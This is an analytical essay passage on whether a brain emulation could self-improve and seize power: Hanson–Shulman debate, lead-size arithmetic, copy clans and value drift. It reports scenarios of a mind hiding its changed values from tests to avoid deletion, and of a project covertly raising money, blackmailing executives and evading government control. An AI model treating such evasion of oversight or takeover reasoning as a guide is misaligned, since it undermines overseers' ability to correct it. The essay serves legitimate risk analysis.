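Even if nobody understood how an upload's mind worked, it might still be improved by trial and error. Researchers could make thousands of copies, alter each one slightly, test them, keep the best and delete the rest. If an experiment went wrong, they could restore a saved version. Chalmers noted that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so blind variation can work in principle. An emulated brain is also much easier to study than a living one, since researchers can record every neuron and repeat an experiment from exactly the same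 starting state. They might therefore come to understand the design fairly soon.

Trial and error has its own limits. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year of testing takes less than nine hours. Hardware that can run 10,000 emulations in real time could complete 10,000 such tests each calendar year, whether it ran many copies slowly or fewer copies faster. But even twenty features with two settings each give more than a million combinations, and testing them all would take over a century. The project would therefore need some idea of which changes are likely to help. It would also have to recognise a cleverer copy. This is fairly easy in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually simpler than finding it, but much harder for political judgement or strategy, where a good decision may look foolish for years.

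Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is his example of a method that isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is another, because once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem more promising, because engineers can keep improving the program, the learning method or the selection process.

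He still thought that fast emulations, or large groups of them, might find an extendible method much sooner than biological researchers would. They might learn to modify emulated brains, or study those brains to work out how thinking works in general. Bostrom's scenario requires the upload itself to be improved, but the extendible method might instead be a way of making AI from scratch. The first superintelligence would then be something the upload built, and the upload would have to control a mind cleverer than itself.

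### The feedback loop

If editing does work, each improvement might make the next one easier to find. Bostrom expressed this in *Superintelligence* as a formula:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Bostrom called the effort put into improving a mind "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Both can change as the mind improves, and what happens depends on which grows faster. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, Benthall (2017) wrote the relationship as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power, R is recalcitrance and t is time, and used it to work through several cases.

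| Effort | Difficulty | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from outside researchers | Constant | Steady: the same gain every year |
| Proportional to the mind's intelligence | Constant | Exponential: doubles at regular intervals |
| Proportional to the mind's intelligence | Also proportional to it | Steady |
| Proportional to the mind's intelligence | Rises faster than the effort | Slower and slower |
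| Any finite amount | Becomes infinite at some limit | Stalls |

The runaway in Bostrom's 2002 scenario corresponds to the second row, or to something faster if difficulty falls. Chalmers called the assumption behind it a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each version of an upload can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first version, on whatever scale is in use. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, as in a case Chalmers considered, the process never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

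A similar loop works for speed and does not require anyone to understand the brain. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are uploads who move onto each new generation of machines. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Manufacturing time would prevent this. If each generation also took six months to manufacture, however fast the designers thought, doublings could never come less than six months apart. Speed would still grow exponentially, doubling almost twice a year, until the machines approached some physical limit.

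Both loops start weakly. *Superintelligence* uses the word "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example of a weak loop. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, making searches 10 per cent faster saves 0.05 per cent of their time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. The first upload, running in real time, would add one researcher to the world's total. It would need a lot of hardware before its efforts outweighed everyone else's, so the loop probably depends on speed and copying before it can depend on cleverness.

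Benthall thought improvements would probably get harder, because a mind finds the easy ones first. He wrote that Bostrom did not mention this possibility, but according to the reading-group summary, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from several kinds of enhancement, and eventually from emulations. Bostrom found it hard to judge how difficult emulations would be to improve. He expected the difficulty to fall soon after the first human emulation, when engineers could work on software instead of scanning more brains. Working on software would plausibly make changes easier to carry out, but engineers would still have to work out which changes to make.

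Benthall argued that self-improvement has a ceiling, using the example of prediction, which nearly every intellectual task requires. A mind can predict better by calculating more accurately, running faster or getting better data, but its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and better data has to come from the outside world. These points are sound and rule out unlimited improvement by self-rewriting alone, but they don't show that the human brain is near the ceiling. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human processing was close to the physical limits, and Benthall said his own argument was not decisive.

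The formula can't settle the dispute because there are no agreed units for intelligence, effort or difficulty. Chalmers noted that an argument that works on one measure of intelligence can fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, on which exponential growth becomes steady growth. He suggested looking at particular abilities instead. Getting better at some of them, such as programming, may make further improvement easier. Others grow only if they are correlated with those, and he considered it an open question whether the ability to take over the world is. An upload could become steadily better at redesigning brains and still be no better than the person it was copied from at winning allies or running a war.

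## Would the first upload have time to take over before rivals appeared?

An upload that can improve itself still has to do so before other people build uploads of their own. In November 2008, Hanson and Carl Shulman debated whether it could on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their posts with some of the comments. ("Foom" is slang for a mind improving itself very quickly.) Hanson and Shulman mostly discussed projects that own uploads, such as a firm or a government programme, while Bostrom imagined an upload with ambitions of its own. A project's lead would help such an upload only if the upload controlled the project or could act against its owners' wishes.

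### Why Hanson expected a close race

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson found it hard to see how the first group to create an upload could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed yet. Exclusive rights to an upload that cost less to run than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so he expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. When one group succeeded, even with a very expensive upload, the news would draw enormous investment into the race. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the other groups would probably be using similar methods already and could copy whatever worked.

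The leader would then have to make its upload cheaper. Engineers would try shortcuts in the emulation and check that the uploaded person stayed sane. Hanson expected the early shortcuts to reduce costs by several factors of ten, and the later ones to be much harder to find. Most progress would come from thousands of small improvements, so the group with the first working upload might lose to one with better engineers, suppliers or relations with regulators. He also thought some project would start selling uploads as soon as they could undercut a human profession, despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be very hard to resist.

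A few days earlier, Hanson had listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap tends to be wide when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be narrow when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards, or need one another's products. He used these factors to explain why some past breakthroughs had one winner and others had many. Early humans left their nearest relatives far behind because useful genes rarely cross between species. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that farming spread about equally through farmers taking new land and neighbours copying them. Industry made Britain dominant for a time, but other countries imitated it. He expected uploads to follow the pattern of farming and industry, with a leading nation perhaps as dominant as Britain once was,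 but far short of a singleton.

All human brains have much the same design, so an edit that makes one upload cleverer has a fair chance of working on another. A rival who already has uploads might therefore get most of the benefit if a spy stole the file. But Yudkowsky pointed out, in a comment about AI, that a human can't simply install an improved brain algorithm. As long as only one project has uploads, other people can learn about its discoveries but can't use them on themselves.

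### Why Shulman thought one project could pull away

Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, starts when Hanson expected sales to begin, once an upload costs less to run than a skilled person costs to hire. The project could then use copies of its uploads as its own engineers, so computing hardware, rather than the supply of expert staff, would limit its progress.

He described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation. The hardware base, *h*, is the number of units of computing hardware the project has. Efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit can run. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

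ds/dt = h × e

where *e* depends on *s*, because a better design lets the same machines run more researchers. Shulman didn't say what form this dependence takes. He noted that steady doubling requires a very specific one. With much less hardware, progress would slow to a crawl, and with ten times more it would explode.

Two simple cases show how much depends on the missing function. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, both double at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes them double ten times as often. If efficiency rises only with the square root of knowledge, efficiency increases by the same amount every month. Extra hardware makes that monthly increase larger but never produces runaway growth.

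Shulman expected the runaway because uploads could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Shortly before this point, a few thousand human researchers of mixed ability would still have been making substantial progress. A government could give the project much of the country's server capacity and so replace them with many millions of copies of the best researchers. He thought this increase would bring large gains even with diminishing returns. Hanson was generally more sceptical of this kind of argument. In notes of a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) published, he said that economic models sometimes contain quantities that could in theory drive each other up very rapidly, but that this rarely happens in practice.

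In the comments, Hanson accused Shulman of "a basic economic confusion". He wrote that being good at making uploads brings in money, but anyone with money can invest in research. He added that the leader doesn't get its upload researchers for free, because it could have sold every hour they spend on research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices while others paid retail. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, large conglomerates would do better than they do.

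Hanson's point about cost is correct, but it helps rivals only if the leader sells uploads. Until then, rivals can't hire an upload at any price, and an extra million dollars buys them much less research than it buys the leader. Shulman also argued that a firm interested only in profit might wait to sell, because its secret would be worth far more after a period of private improvement and selling uploads would probably give the secret away. James Miller, another guest contributor, argued in Hanson's defense that a slower firm that expected to make money in the long run could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader would have no advantage in raising funds. That seems right, but borrowed money wouldn't give the slower firm the knowledge it lacks.

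A private project would also need to get hardware without attracting attention. Shulman thought any government that understood what was happening would seize the project. He suggested that its uploads could earn money by writing music, books and computer games, which an existing company would sell online without saying who made them. The project could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and executives and offer proof, such as a long original text on any subject, written immediately on request. It could then promise them a share or blackmail them, though each contact would risk discovery.

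He was fairly optimistic about keeping secrets. Companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for months, and the Manhattan Project hid its work on the first atomic bomb from Germany better than from the Soviet Union, with which many of its scientists sympathised. Hanson agreed that people can sometimes keep secrets, but claimed that human projects leak far more than early humans did to chimpanzees.

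If Shulman is right that governments would step in, the leader in uploading would be a state with an army, and any upload would start out under guard. That would make a takeover by the state more likely and one by the upload harder, at least until the upload controls the machines and weapons that guard it. Shulman described a state giving its uploads that control, with some running military robots, others monitoring the population, and the rest doing research until the state could rule the whole planet.

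Hanson doubted that anyone would want to do this. He said that uploads were no more a winner-take-all technology than most other technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs, and compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants". He wrote that war is rare and getting rarer, and that people who assume everyone else is planning a total war can bring one about. Shulman replied that conquerors have often spared people because they could trade with them or tax them, and that biological workers would lose this protection if their labour was worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. Miller expected an arms race in which the American and Chinese militaries would both prefer to go slowly but would each gain by taking risks to win. These arguments concern the motives of states, which would matter much less if an upload with the motives of Bostrom's egoist had already escaped their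 control.

### What a lead of a year is worth

Suppose the nearest rival is twelve months behind, about as far as Hanson thought likely. The leader is then about 4,000 (2¹²) times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every month, but twice as capable if it doubles every year. In general, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit in the lead.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over a rival 12 months behind | Over a rival 3 months behind |
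|---|---|---|
| Month | 4,096 times | 8 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| Year | 2 times | 1.2 times |

The calculation assumes that a single number can represent capability, that both sides improve along the same path at the same rate, and that capability keeps doubling. It also assumes that nothing leaks and nobody intervenes. One theft could cut a twelve-month lead to three months, which with monthly doubling would reduce the advantage from 4,096 times to 8. If a government shut down the leader's data centre, the advantage would disappear.

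The doublings might also run out. If they stopped after six months, the leader would reach 64 times its starting level, and the rival would catch up by the eighteenth month. The leader would have to do something irreversible before then, and much of what it might want to do, such as building factories or weapons, wouldn't become 64 times faster just because its research had.

A leader that wants to take over must also be stronger than the rest of the world together, as Hanson stressed in the 2011 debate. If one upload does the work of one good researcher, and the world has a million such researchers, the upload needs 20 doublings to match their total, which takes 20 months at one doubling a month. By then, a rival a year behind has doubled eight times and does the work of 256 researchers. It is far weaker than the leader, but it has had eight months to call for help. A project that could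 run a million uploads on the first day would not need those 20 months.

This is why emulation might produce either one winner or several. *Superintelligence 27*, another reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, suggests that uploads might bring a slower takeoff than AI, perhaps because they would leave less spare hardware or would be faster and more numerous than humans without being much cleverer. A slower takeoff makes a world with several powers more likely. But uploads would also extend the lead of whoever developed them first.

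### Which technology arrives last

As the idea of hardware overhang suggests, the number of uploads a project can run on the first day depends mainly on whether scanning, brain modelling or computing power comes last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated the arrival of emulation 100,000 times, choosing each run's inputs at random from ranges he thought reasonable, such as a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion. In each run, emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready.

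Computing power came last in 56 per cent of the runs, brain modelling in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When Sandberg used older data on the cost of computing, modelling came last most often, at 51 per cent. He warned that the results depend heavily on the model and that many of the inputs were his own guesses. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about which will come last, and the differences between the three cases are more useful.

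If computing power is the last requirement for uploading to be met, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for machines big enough for a human. When those machines arrive, a million dollars of hardware will run at most one upload in real time, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. In Miller's guest post, for example, a group with $300 million rents several billion dollars' worth of computers for a thousand hours and gets an upload that needs ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. An upload this slow could hardly take over anything, especially since other groups would see it coming and have years to respond.

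If brain modelling comes last, the scans and computers already exist and only the knowledge is missing. Sandberg noted that the breakthrough might then come suddenly, long after outsiders had concluded that the field was making no progress. Somebody might then be able to run a great many uploads at once. In half of Sandberg's runs, a million dollars bought fewer than 1,000 uploads, but in the top quarter it bought several billion or more, and in the top tenth at least 10¹⁶. The largest numbers came from runs in which the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple and computers had already become very cheap, and he was unsure how plausible those runs were. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom also thought that the order of the three technologies would affect how much warning people get.

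If scanning comes last, the first project may have plenty of computers but only a few scanned people, so nearly all the early uploads would be copies of those few. Sandberg considered this a distinct risk of late scanning. It is the closest of the three cases to Bostrom's scenario, because copies of one person could make up most of the new population from the beginning.

Emulation may also give less warning than other technologies because a brain model that is almost right can be useless. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that the quality of an emulation rises very sharply once the technology is good enough. The wiki's author took this as an admission that uploads would lead to something like a local takeover. But a sharp threshold only gives the first group across it a capability that rivals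 lack until they cross it too. If the nearest rival is a year behind, how much that year matters depends on the doubling time.

### Early or late, open or closed

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and what policy could do about them. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order of the research that precedes emulation.

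They thought it broadly safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. If the first upload runs slowly and in few copies, other people have time to build their own, change the law or turn it off. If computers have had another thirty years to improve, the same scientific breakthrough might produce a large population of uploads overnight. Hanson had made a similar argument in 1994 about inequality between the first uploads and everyone else. But early arrival would also give society less time to prepare. Sandberg wrote in the paper on his simulations that adapting to emulation might take decades of work across the world.

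Their second conclusion, which they called weaker and more dependent on the scenario, was that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The first population of uploads would then include more people. If hundreds of scans are waiting when the modelling problem is solved, hundreds of different people could start at about the same time, and none would have a head start. However, this is also the case in which Sandberg's simulations allow sudden breakthroughs and large amounts of spare hardware. The extra people would help only if somebody ran them, and a project with a thousand scans might still choose one person and copy her a million times.

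The risk depends partly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg considered emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time. An upload would then have to pay for more hardware, and the seller could refuse. If processor time is easy to steal, an upload could multiply on other people's machines, and they thought emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between states. The estimate that a botnet of home computers could barely run one upload suggests that thieves would have to break into large data centres.

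Security also determines whether the research should be open. If the computers that run uploads can be made secure, they argued, publishing the technology would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. Publication lets rivals start at almost the same time as the leader, which keeps the leader's advantage small even if capability doubles quickly. But it also gives the methods to people who would run uploads on stolen machines. Secrecy would do little to prevent this if computers are easy to break into, because the methods could be stolen too.

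Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that security may be achievable. They therefore tentatively suggested that researchers work towards emulation with open scientific methods and free software. Such a policy is meant to prevent projects like Shulman's, although a government could still use the published research and keep its own improvements secret.

### Would the copies act as one?

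Hanson didn't see how a leader could take over the world "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel". Shulman answered that copying an upload is an easy way to create a cartel. A project could choose people with relevant skills and a common ideology, and soon have millions of workers who, at first, had exactly the same aims. Together they could buy hardware in many countries, lobby governments and make deals.

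Hanson replied, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He expected firms to choose people who stayed sane as uploads and could earn high wages, and he saw no reason for those people to be unusually loyal. Shulman thought it would be in a firm's interest to choose loyal people. Its chief executive might upload close friends or family and test whether they still shared the same goals. Copies who disagreed could vote and enforce the result on one another. They would also know that breaking up their alliance would probably lead to ruthless competition, which most of them wanted to avoid.

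To stop the copies from drifting apart, Shulman proposed regularly restoring them to saved versions and having earlier versions check how learning or editing had changed a copy's values. Restored copies forget what they have learned since the save. This might still work well for a few months of engineering, if the project let one copy study, tested it, and then replaced the others with duplicates of it. It is harder to imagine this working for governors and soldiers spread across the world, because they need to remember recent events.

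Shulman developed the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). A superorganism is a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, somewhat as worker ants do for a colony. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour such groups. An example from his 2008 posts helps explain why. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice know one computer language, and a new language makes them obsolete. Copies of Bob, who know the new language, will do the work for less, so the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware and face deletion. If each Alice cares most about her own survival, they have a strong reason to rebel. But if they care about the Alices as a group, one of them can learn the new language and the others can give up their hardware to copies of her, so the group keeps its work without rebelling.

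A clan like that could be formidable in a struggle for power. Its members could take on missions they wouldn't survive, accept deletion when the group needed the hardware, and trust one another with secrets they couldn't safely share with strangers. Millions of workers could then pursue one person's aims without the bargaining and betrayal that usually limit a ruler.

Hanson thought that society could manage the Alices without turning them into a superorganism. He suggested putting devices in their hardware that could disable it, introducing new versions gradually so that rebels couldn't easily coordinate, and using widely separated machines for copies that would become obsolete at the same time. Employers could train a clan in several skills so that the clan would outlast any one skill, or avoid minds that had rebelled in simulations. Other copies of the same person could own the hardware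 and switch it off. Shulman replied that anyone with such powerful methods of control could also use them to build a singleton. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking a worker's record fell far short of that. Shulman also asked what chance Hanson gave a secret government project with a six-month lead, but Hanson didn't offer a number in the comments that he and Yudkowsky reprinted.

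The disagreement about twins depends on what the original person wants. Two copies of someone who wants to cure malaria can share the work, but two copies of someone who wants to rule the world may each want to be the ruler. Although their values are identical, "me" refers to a different person for each copy, and more exact copying makes them more evenly matched rivals. This is a problem for Bostrom's scenario, which requires an egoist. She could avoid it by never copying herself, but she would then depend on speed and self-improvement alone. She might also regard all her copies as herself, in which case she could be generous to them and as selfish as ever towards outsiders. People probably differ on whether they would see a copy this way, and nobody can be sure until they have one.

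According to the 2010 paper, the cohesion of superorganisms could make them more likely to override human values, but it might also make problems of global coordination easier to solve. Shulman had suggested in 2008 that a state with a lead in uploads, and with copies that could monitor one another, might disarm the world's dictatorships or prevent a wasteful race to use up the resources of space. He had in mind social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians who wanted to avoid something worse, but he recognised that someone like Stalin could run the same kind of project. He also warned that a ruling group with noble intentions could plausibly drift towards keeping the future for itself. He preferred treaties with inspections to trusting the motives of whoever was ahead.

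## Would an amplified upload keep the values of the person it was copied from?

Choosing a decent person to upload only helps if the upload stays decent. An upload that thinks a thousand times faster than the original person, rewrites its own brain and lives for thousands of subjective years might end up having little in common with that person. If so, starting from a human may be no safer than building an AI from scratch.

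Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about that the earlier mind would not have endorsed. Taking up jazz, for example, is not value drift unless the person's younger self would have disapproved. Preventing drift would not ensure that the original's values were good for anyone else. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, points out that humans are not aligned to one another.

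### Small errors in the copy

Even with a perfect scan, an emulation's accuracy is limited by its rules for how neurons respond and change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author used the AI model Claude extensively for estimates and writing, divides these rules by timescale. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and connections form and disappear over days and weeks. Researchers understand the fast responses fairly well but know much less about the slow changes, which produce learning. Nobody can watch the same synapse change in an intact brain, because the methods that are sharp enough to show single synapses also destroy the tissue.

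The fast responses also seem to tolerate error. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Learning is easier to disrupt. Some common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo's author infers that an upload with slightly wrong learning rules would probably speak coherently, but would diverge from its original as if it were on a drug for years. It would be recognisable, but its personality and emotional control would be different. Larger errors might push it into states that no living brain can reach.

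This argument relies on an analogy, and for small errors the analogy is less alarming than it sounds, since most people who take antidepressants for years still love their families. But an upload with small errors could pass every test in its first month, whereas somebody would notice if an upload went mad, as Hanson's failed uploads did.

Values may also be harder to copy than intelligence. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argued that the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, while innate drives, including those that make people compassionate or lonely, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different. The reader estimated that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which 3,000 groups would take three centuries. The reader was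 arguing for faster brain mapping, but if this account is right, a project could reproduce human intelligence long before it reproduced the drives behind human values. An exact scan would copy the groups without anyone understanding them, but only if the rules for their unusual cells were also correct.

Another reader suggested emulating flies, mice and small primates first. Tests can show whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, and the project would learn which biological details matter before it risked emulating a human. This would catch many mistakes. However, mice don't make promises, so testing them can't show whether an upload would keep its promises, and the memo's author thinks long-term behaviour is particularly hard to check.

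### Gaps filled by machine learning

If the biological data is incomplete, engineers can train the missing parts of an emulation by choosing a flexible learning rule for its neurons and adjusting the rule until the whole model performs well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* cites two fruit fly models from 2024 that set some of their parameters in roughly this way, one by matching overall behaviour and the other by performance on a task. The essay is mainly about the danger that emulation research will speed up AI, but its discussion of training is directly relevant to whether the finished upload would be human.

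Many different rules can pass the same test. It is much easier to find components that make a brain model work than to find the ones humans have, and easier to score a model for usefulness than for being like a person. The essay's author imagines an almost-emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges because its trained learning rules are as effective as those of human neurons but not the same. It becomes a general intelligence that grows more and more alien while still learning perfectly well.

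Suppose a friend lies to the emulation. For the first half minute, it may react exactly as the original would have, because the reaction depends on connections that the scan recorded. Whether it then learns to distrust that friend, everybody, or nobody depends on the learning rule. After a thousand such lessons, its character could be very different from the original's, and the 30-second test would not have predicted the change.

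One way to avoid this is to infer a neuron's behaviour from its visible structure instead of training the model to perform. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which the essay discusses, favours this approach and cites an experiment on mouse cortex in which synapse size reliably predicted synapse strength. The essay's author replies that the experiment recovers only one electrical property, and that slower changes in gene activity and cell shape would still be missing.

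Another way to preserve the person's values is to leave out learning. One commenter expected projects to make "t-humans", which reproduce a person's behaviour for t seconds. A project could restart one before it had time to diverge from the person. The essay's author wondered what a 30-second human could do that a modern AI could not. An upload restarted every 30 seconds could hardly become a transcending upload, since it would not remember its previous improvements.

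The gap-filling argument is convincing about the limits of short tests, but it gives no estimate of how far a trained rule would stray. It also applies only to an imperfect emulation. Its author thinks a true emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned, apparently with humanity, but warns that it would be very powerful and disconnected from other people.

### Speed and isolation

An accurate copy can still change through experience, and a fast upload has a great deal of experience in a short time.

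| Speed | Calendar time for ten subjective years | How long a one-minute answer from a human seems to take |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 2 years | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 times human | 3.7 days | 17 hours |
| 10,000 times human | 9 hours | 1 week |

In the lower two rows, ordinary conversation is impossible. The upload could talk to others running at its own speed, but if it is the first upload, or if the others are its copies, it could spend subjective years without hearing from anyone who sees things differently. Engineers might remove its need for company, but that need is probably closely connected to much of what makes people care about one another, so removing it could change the upload's values more than loneliness would.

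*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, another LessWrong essay, is the fullest defence of uploads on this question. Its author accepts that an upload could turn against its original if it were run 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane, but thinks a competent project would avoid this. A reader objected in the comments that sanity isn't enough. The reader's own values had changed in ten years at normal speed, and they argued that a fast copy would diverge much sooner because it would live such a different life and find conversation duller.

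There is no good evidence about what happens to a human mind after several centuries. Adults' preferences seem to become steadier with age, which is encouraging, but nobody has lived long enough to show whether this continues.

Uploads may not be able to run at high speeds at first. The 2026 memo puts the limit at about five times human speed on current kinds of hardware. A detailed brain model has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At ten times human speed, a cluster of 20,000 processors would have only 10 microseconds for each update, and the calculation alone takes about 11. If this is right, an early upload could keep its friends if it were patient with their slower pace. But better chips or a simpler brain model would raise the limit, and an upload determined to become superhuman would look for both.

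### Editing and selection

The memo argues that if even small biochemical changes affect personality, the far larger change of making someone substantially more intelligent would have effects that are very hard to interpret. An edit can also change values indirectly. For instance, removing boredom might remove what used to make the person reconsider an obsession.

Small risks also add up over many edits. If each edit has a 99 per cent chance of leaving her values intact, the chance that they survive 100 edits is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per edit, it is about 90 per cent. At 99 per cent per edit, her values would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving the 49 improvements in the earlier illustration of runaway growth.

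These figures are only illustrations, and they assume that the risks are independent, which may not be true. If the main danger is a hidden flaw in the editing method, the edits may either all preserve the values or all fail to, and the chance that the values survive all 100 could be close to 99 per cent. Dependence can also make a failure worse, because an upload that has become slightly less cautious may approve later edits that the original would have refused.

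The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes bad edits, but the quality of checking can matter as much as the quality of editing. If reviewers catch nine bad edits out of ten and restore the previous version, the risk per edit falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance of getting through 100 edits without an uncorrected bad one then rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

An upload's values can also change by degrees. If each edit moves them one small step in a random direction, many of the steps cancel out, and after 100 edits the values will typically be about ten steps from where they began. If something pushes every step in the same direction, they will be 100 steps away.

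Selection could provide that push, without anyone intending it, if the project improves its uploads by trial and error. Suppose 1 per cent of the altered copies have lost their scruples, and these are ten times as likely as the rest to get a top score, perhaps because they cheat or drive themselves harder. If the project makes each new generation from the top scorers, and the trait passes on, the unscrupulous share rises to 9 per cent after one round, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. Even if they are only twice as likely to get a top score, they become a majority after seven rounds. The project could test for scruples too, but a copy that knows it will be deleted for failing has a good reason to hide what has changed.

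Competition between projects can have the same effect. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* asked which would win, a company that uses only faithful uploads or one that abandons the human design and gives its minds a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. The essay's author replied that the law might ban reckless modification, or that uploads might learn to improve themselves safely with almost no disadvantage. Both are possible, but an upload in a race could not count on either.

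### Would it protect its original?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins its defence with introspection. The author would not exploit an emulation of their own mind, and doubts that the emulation would scheme against them, even if it ran much faster. Both would want to protect the same family and learn the answers to the same mathematical problems.

Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts on the wishes the original had before the upload and gives no special weight to its own welfare. The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not others. Either claim could fail if the emulation is mistreated. Torture could probably turn almost any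 emulation against its original, and an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to take back the life it remembers as its own.

The author applies the weak claim to a singleton by imagining that a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person is emulated and the emulation becomes the supreme power in the world. If the emulation has a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, the author expects it would very probably protect the original person and try to improve her life. It would also not want its successors to harm her, so if a later, self-improved version did, the emulation would have failed by its own standards.

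This guarantee is modest, because a world where one woman lives in great comfort and everybody else has lost everything would satisfy it. The author also declines to defend the weak claim at length, having never seen a solid argument against it, so the support is mostly the author's own feeling. Many readers will feel the same way about their past selves, but a living original, unlike a past self, would compete with the upload, having an equal claim to the same house, savings and marriage.

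The original person may no longer be alive. According to the 2026 memo, scanning would require killing them, at least temporarily. The upload could then be sentimental only about a memory of that person or a saved first copy.

Even if an upload copies someone's values exactly, any value that refers to "I" has to refer to the right person. The essay's author wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. An emulation with this wish has to read "I" as meaning itself, and the author accepts that this translation can fail for people whose wishes are closely tied to who and where they are. If the original is an egoist like the one Bostrom describes, even a successful translation is hardly reassuring, because the upload then has no obvious reason to include her in its plans.

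The author largely concedes the point about long-run drift. After a single upload, the two minds would diverge unless somebody prevented it, and the emulation would have to keep studying its original to maintain an accurate idea of what she wants. The author suspects that in most cases strong sufficiency would eventually decay into weak sufficiency, or perhaps something worse.

### Ways to hold values steady

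The simplest safeguard is Shulman's idea of having saved versions check how a copy's values have changed. They should compare the copy with the first, unedited version, not just the previous one. If each of 100 edits shifts the copy's values by an amount too small to worry about, every check against the previous version will pass, but the total change may be enormous.

An old version may be a poor judge, though. It is less intelligent than the mind it is examining, so it might reject a real moral insight because it can't follow the reasoning, or accept a terrible idea because the newer version argues for it so well. A project can insist on the check while it controls the hardware, but an upload that has already taken over can be examined only if it agrees.

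Running an upload more slowly would make any kind of review easier. If reviews happen every month, an upload running at five times human speed lives through five months between reviews, and one running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 83 years. However, a slower upload would have a smaller lead over rivals.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that the upload could also become more capable without altering itself, by writing software tools. A tool here is roughly a program that works for reasons its user understands, unlike a large trained system, whose workings nobody understands. Using such tools would leave the upload's values unchanged, just as a better calculator doesn't change a person's values. The author doubts that tools alone would let uploads compete with less scrupulous forms of AI, and thinks that sooner or later they would have to become more rational themselves.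 They would then face the tiling problem, which is how a mind can build a smarter successor that it can't fully predict and still have good reason to trust the goals of that successor and the ones that follow. Starting with human values does not solve this problem, but the mind working on it would start out on humanity's side, and with an upload's speed it could do a lot of research before taking any risks.

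Avoiding edits might not be enough to preserve an upload's values. TsviBT, a contributor to LessWrong, argues that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. On that view, an upload's discoveries could transform it even if nobody edited its neurons, much as people sometimes lose their religion through reading.

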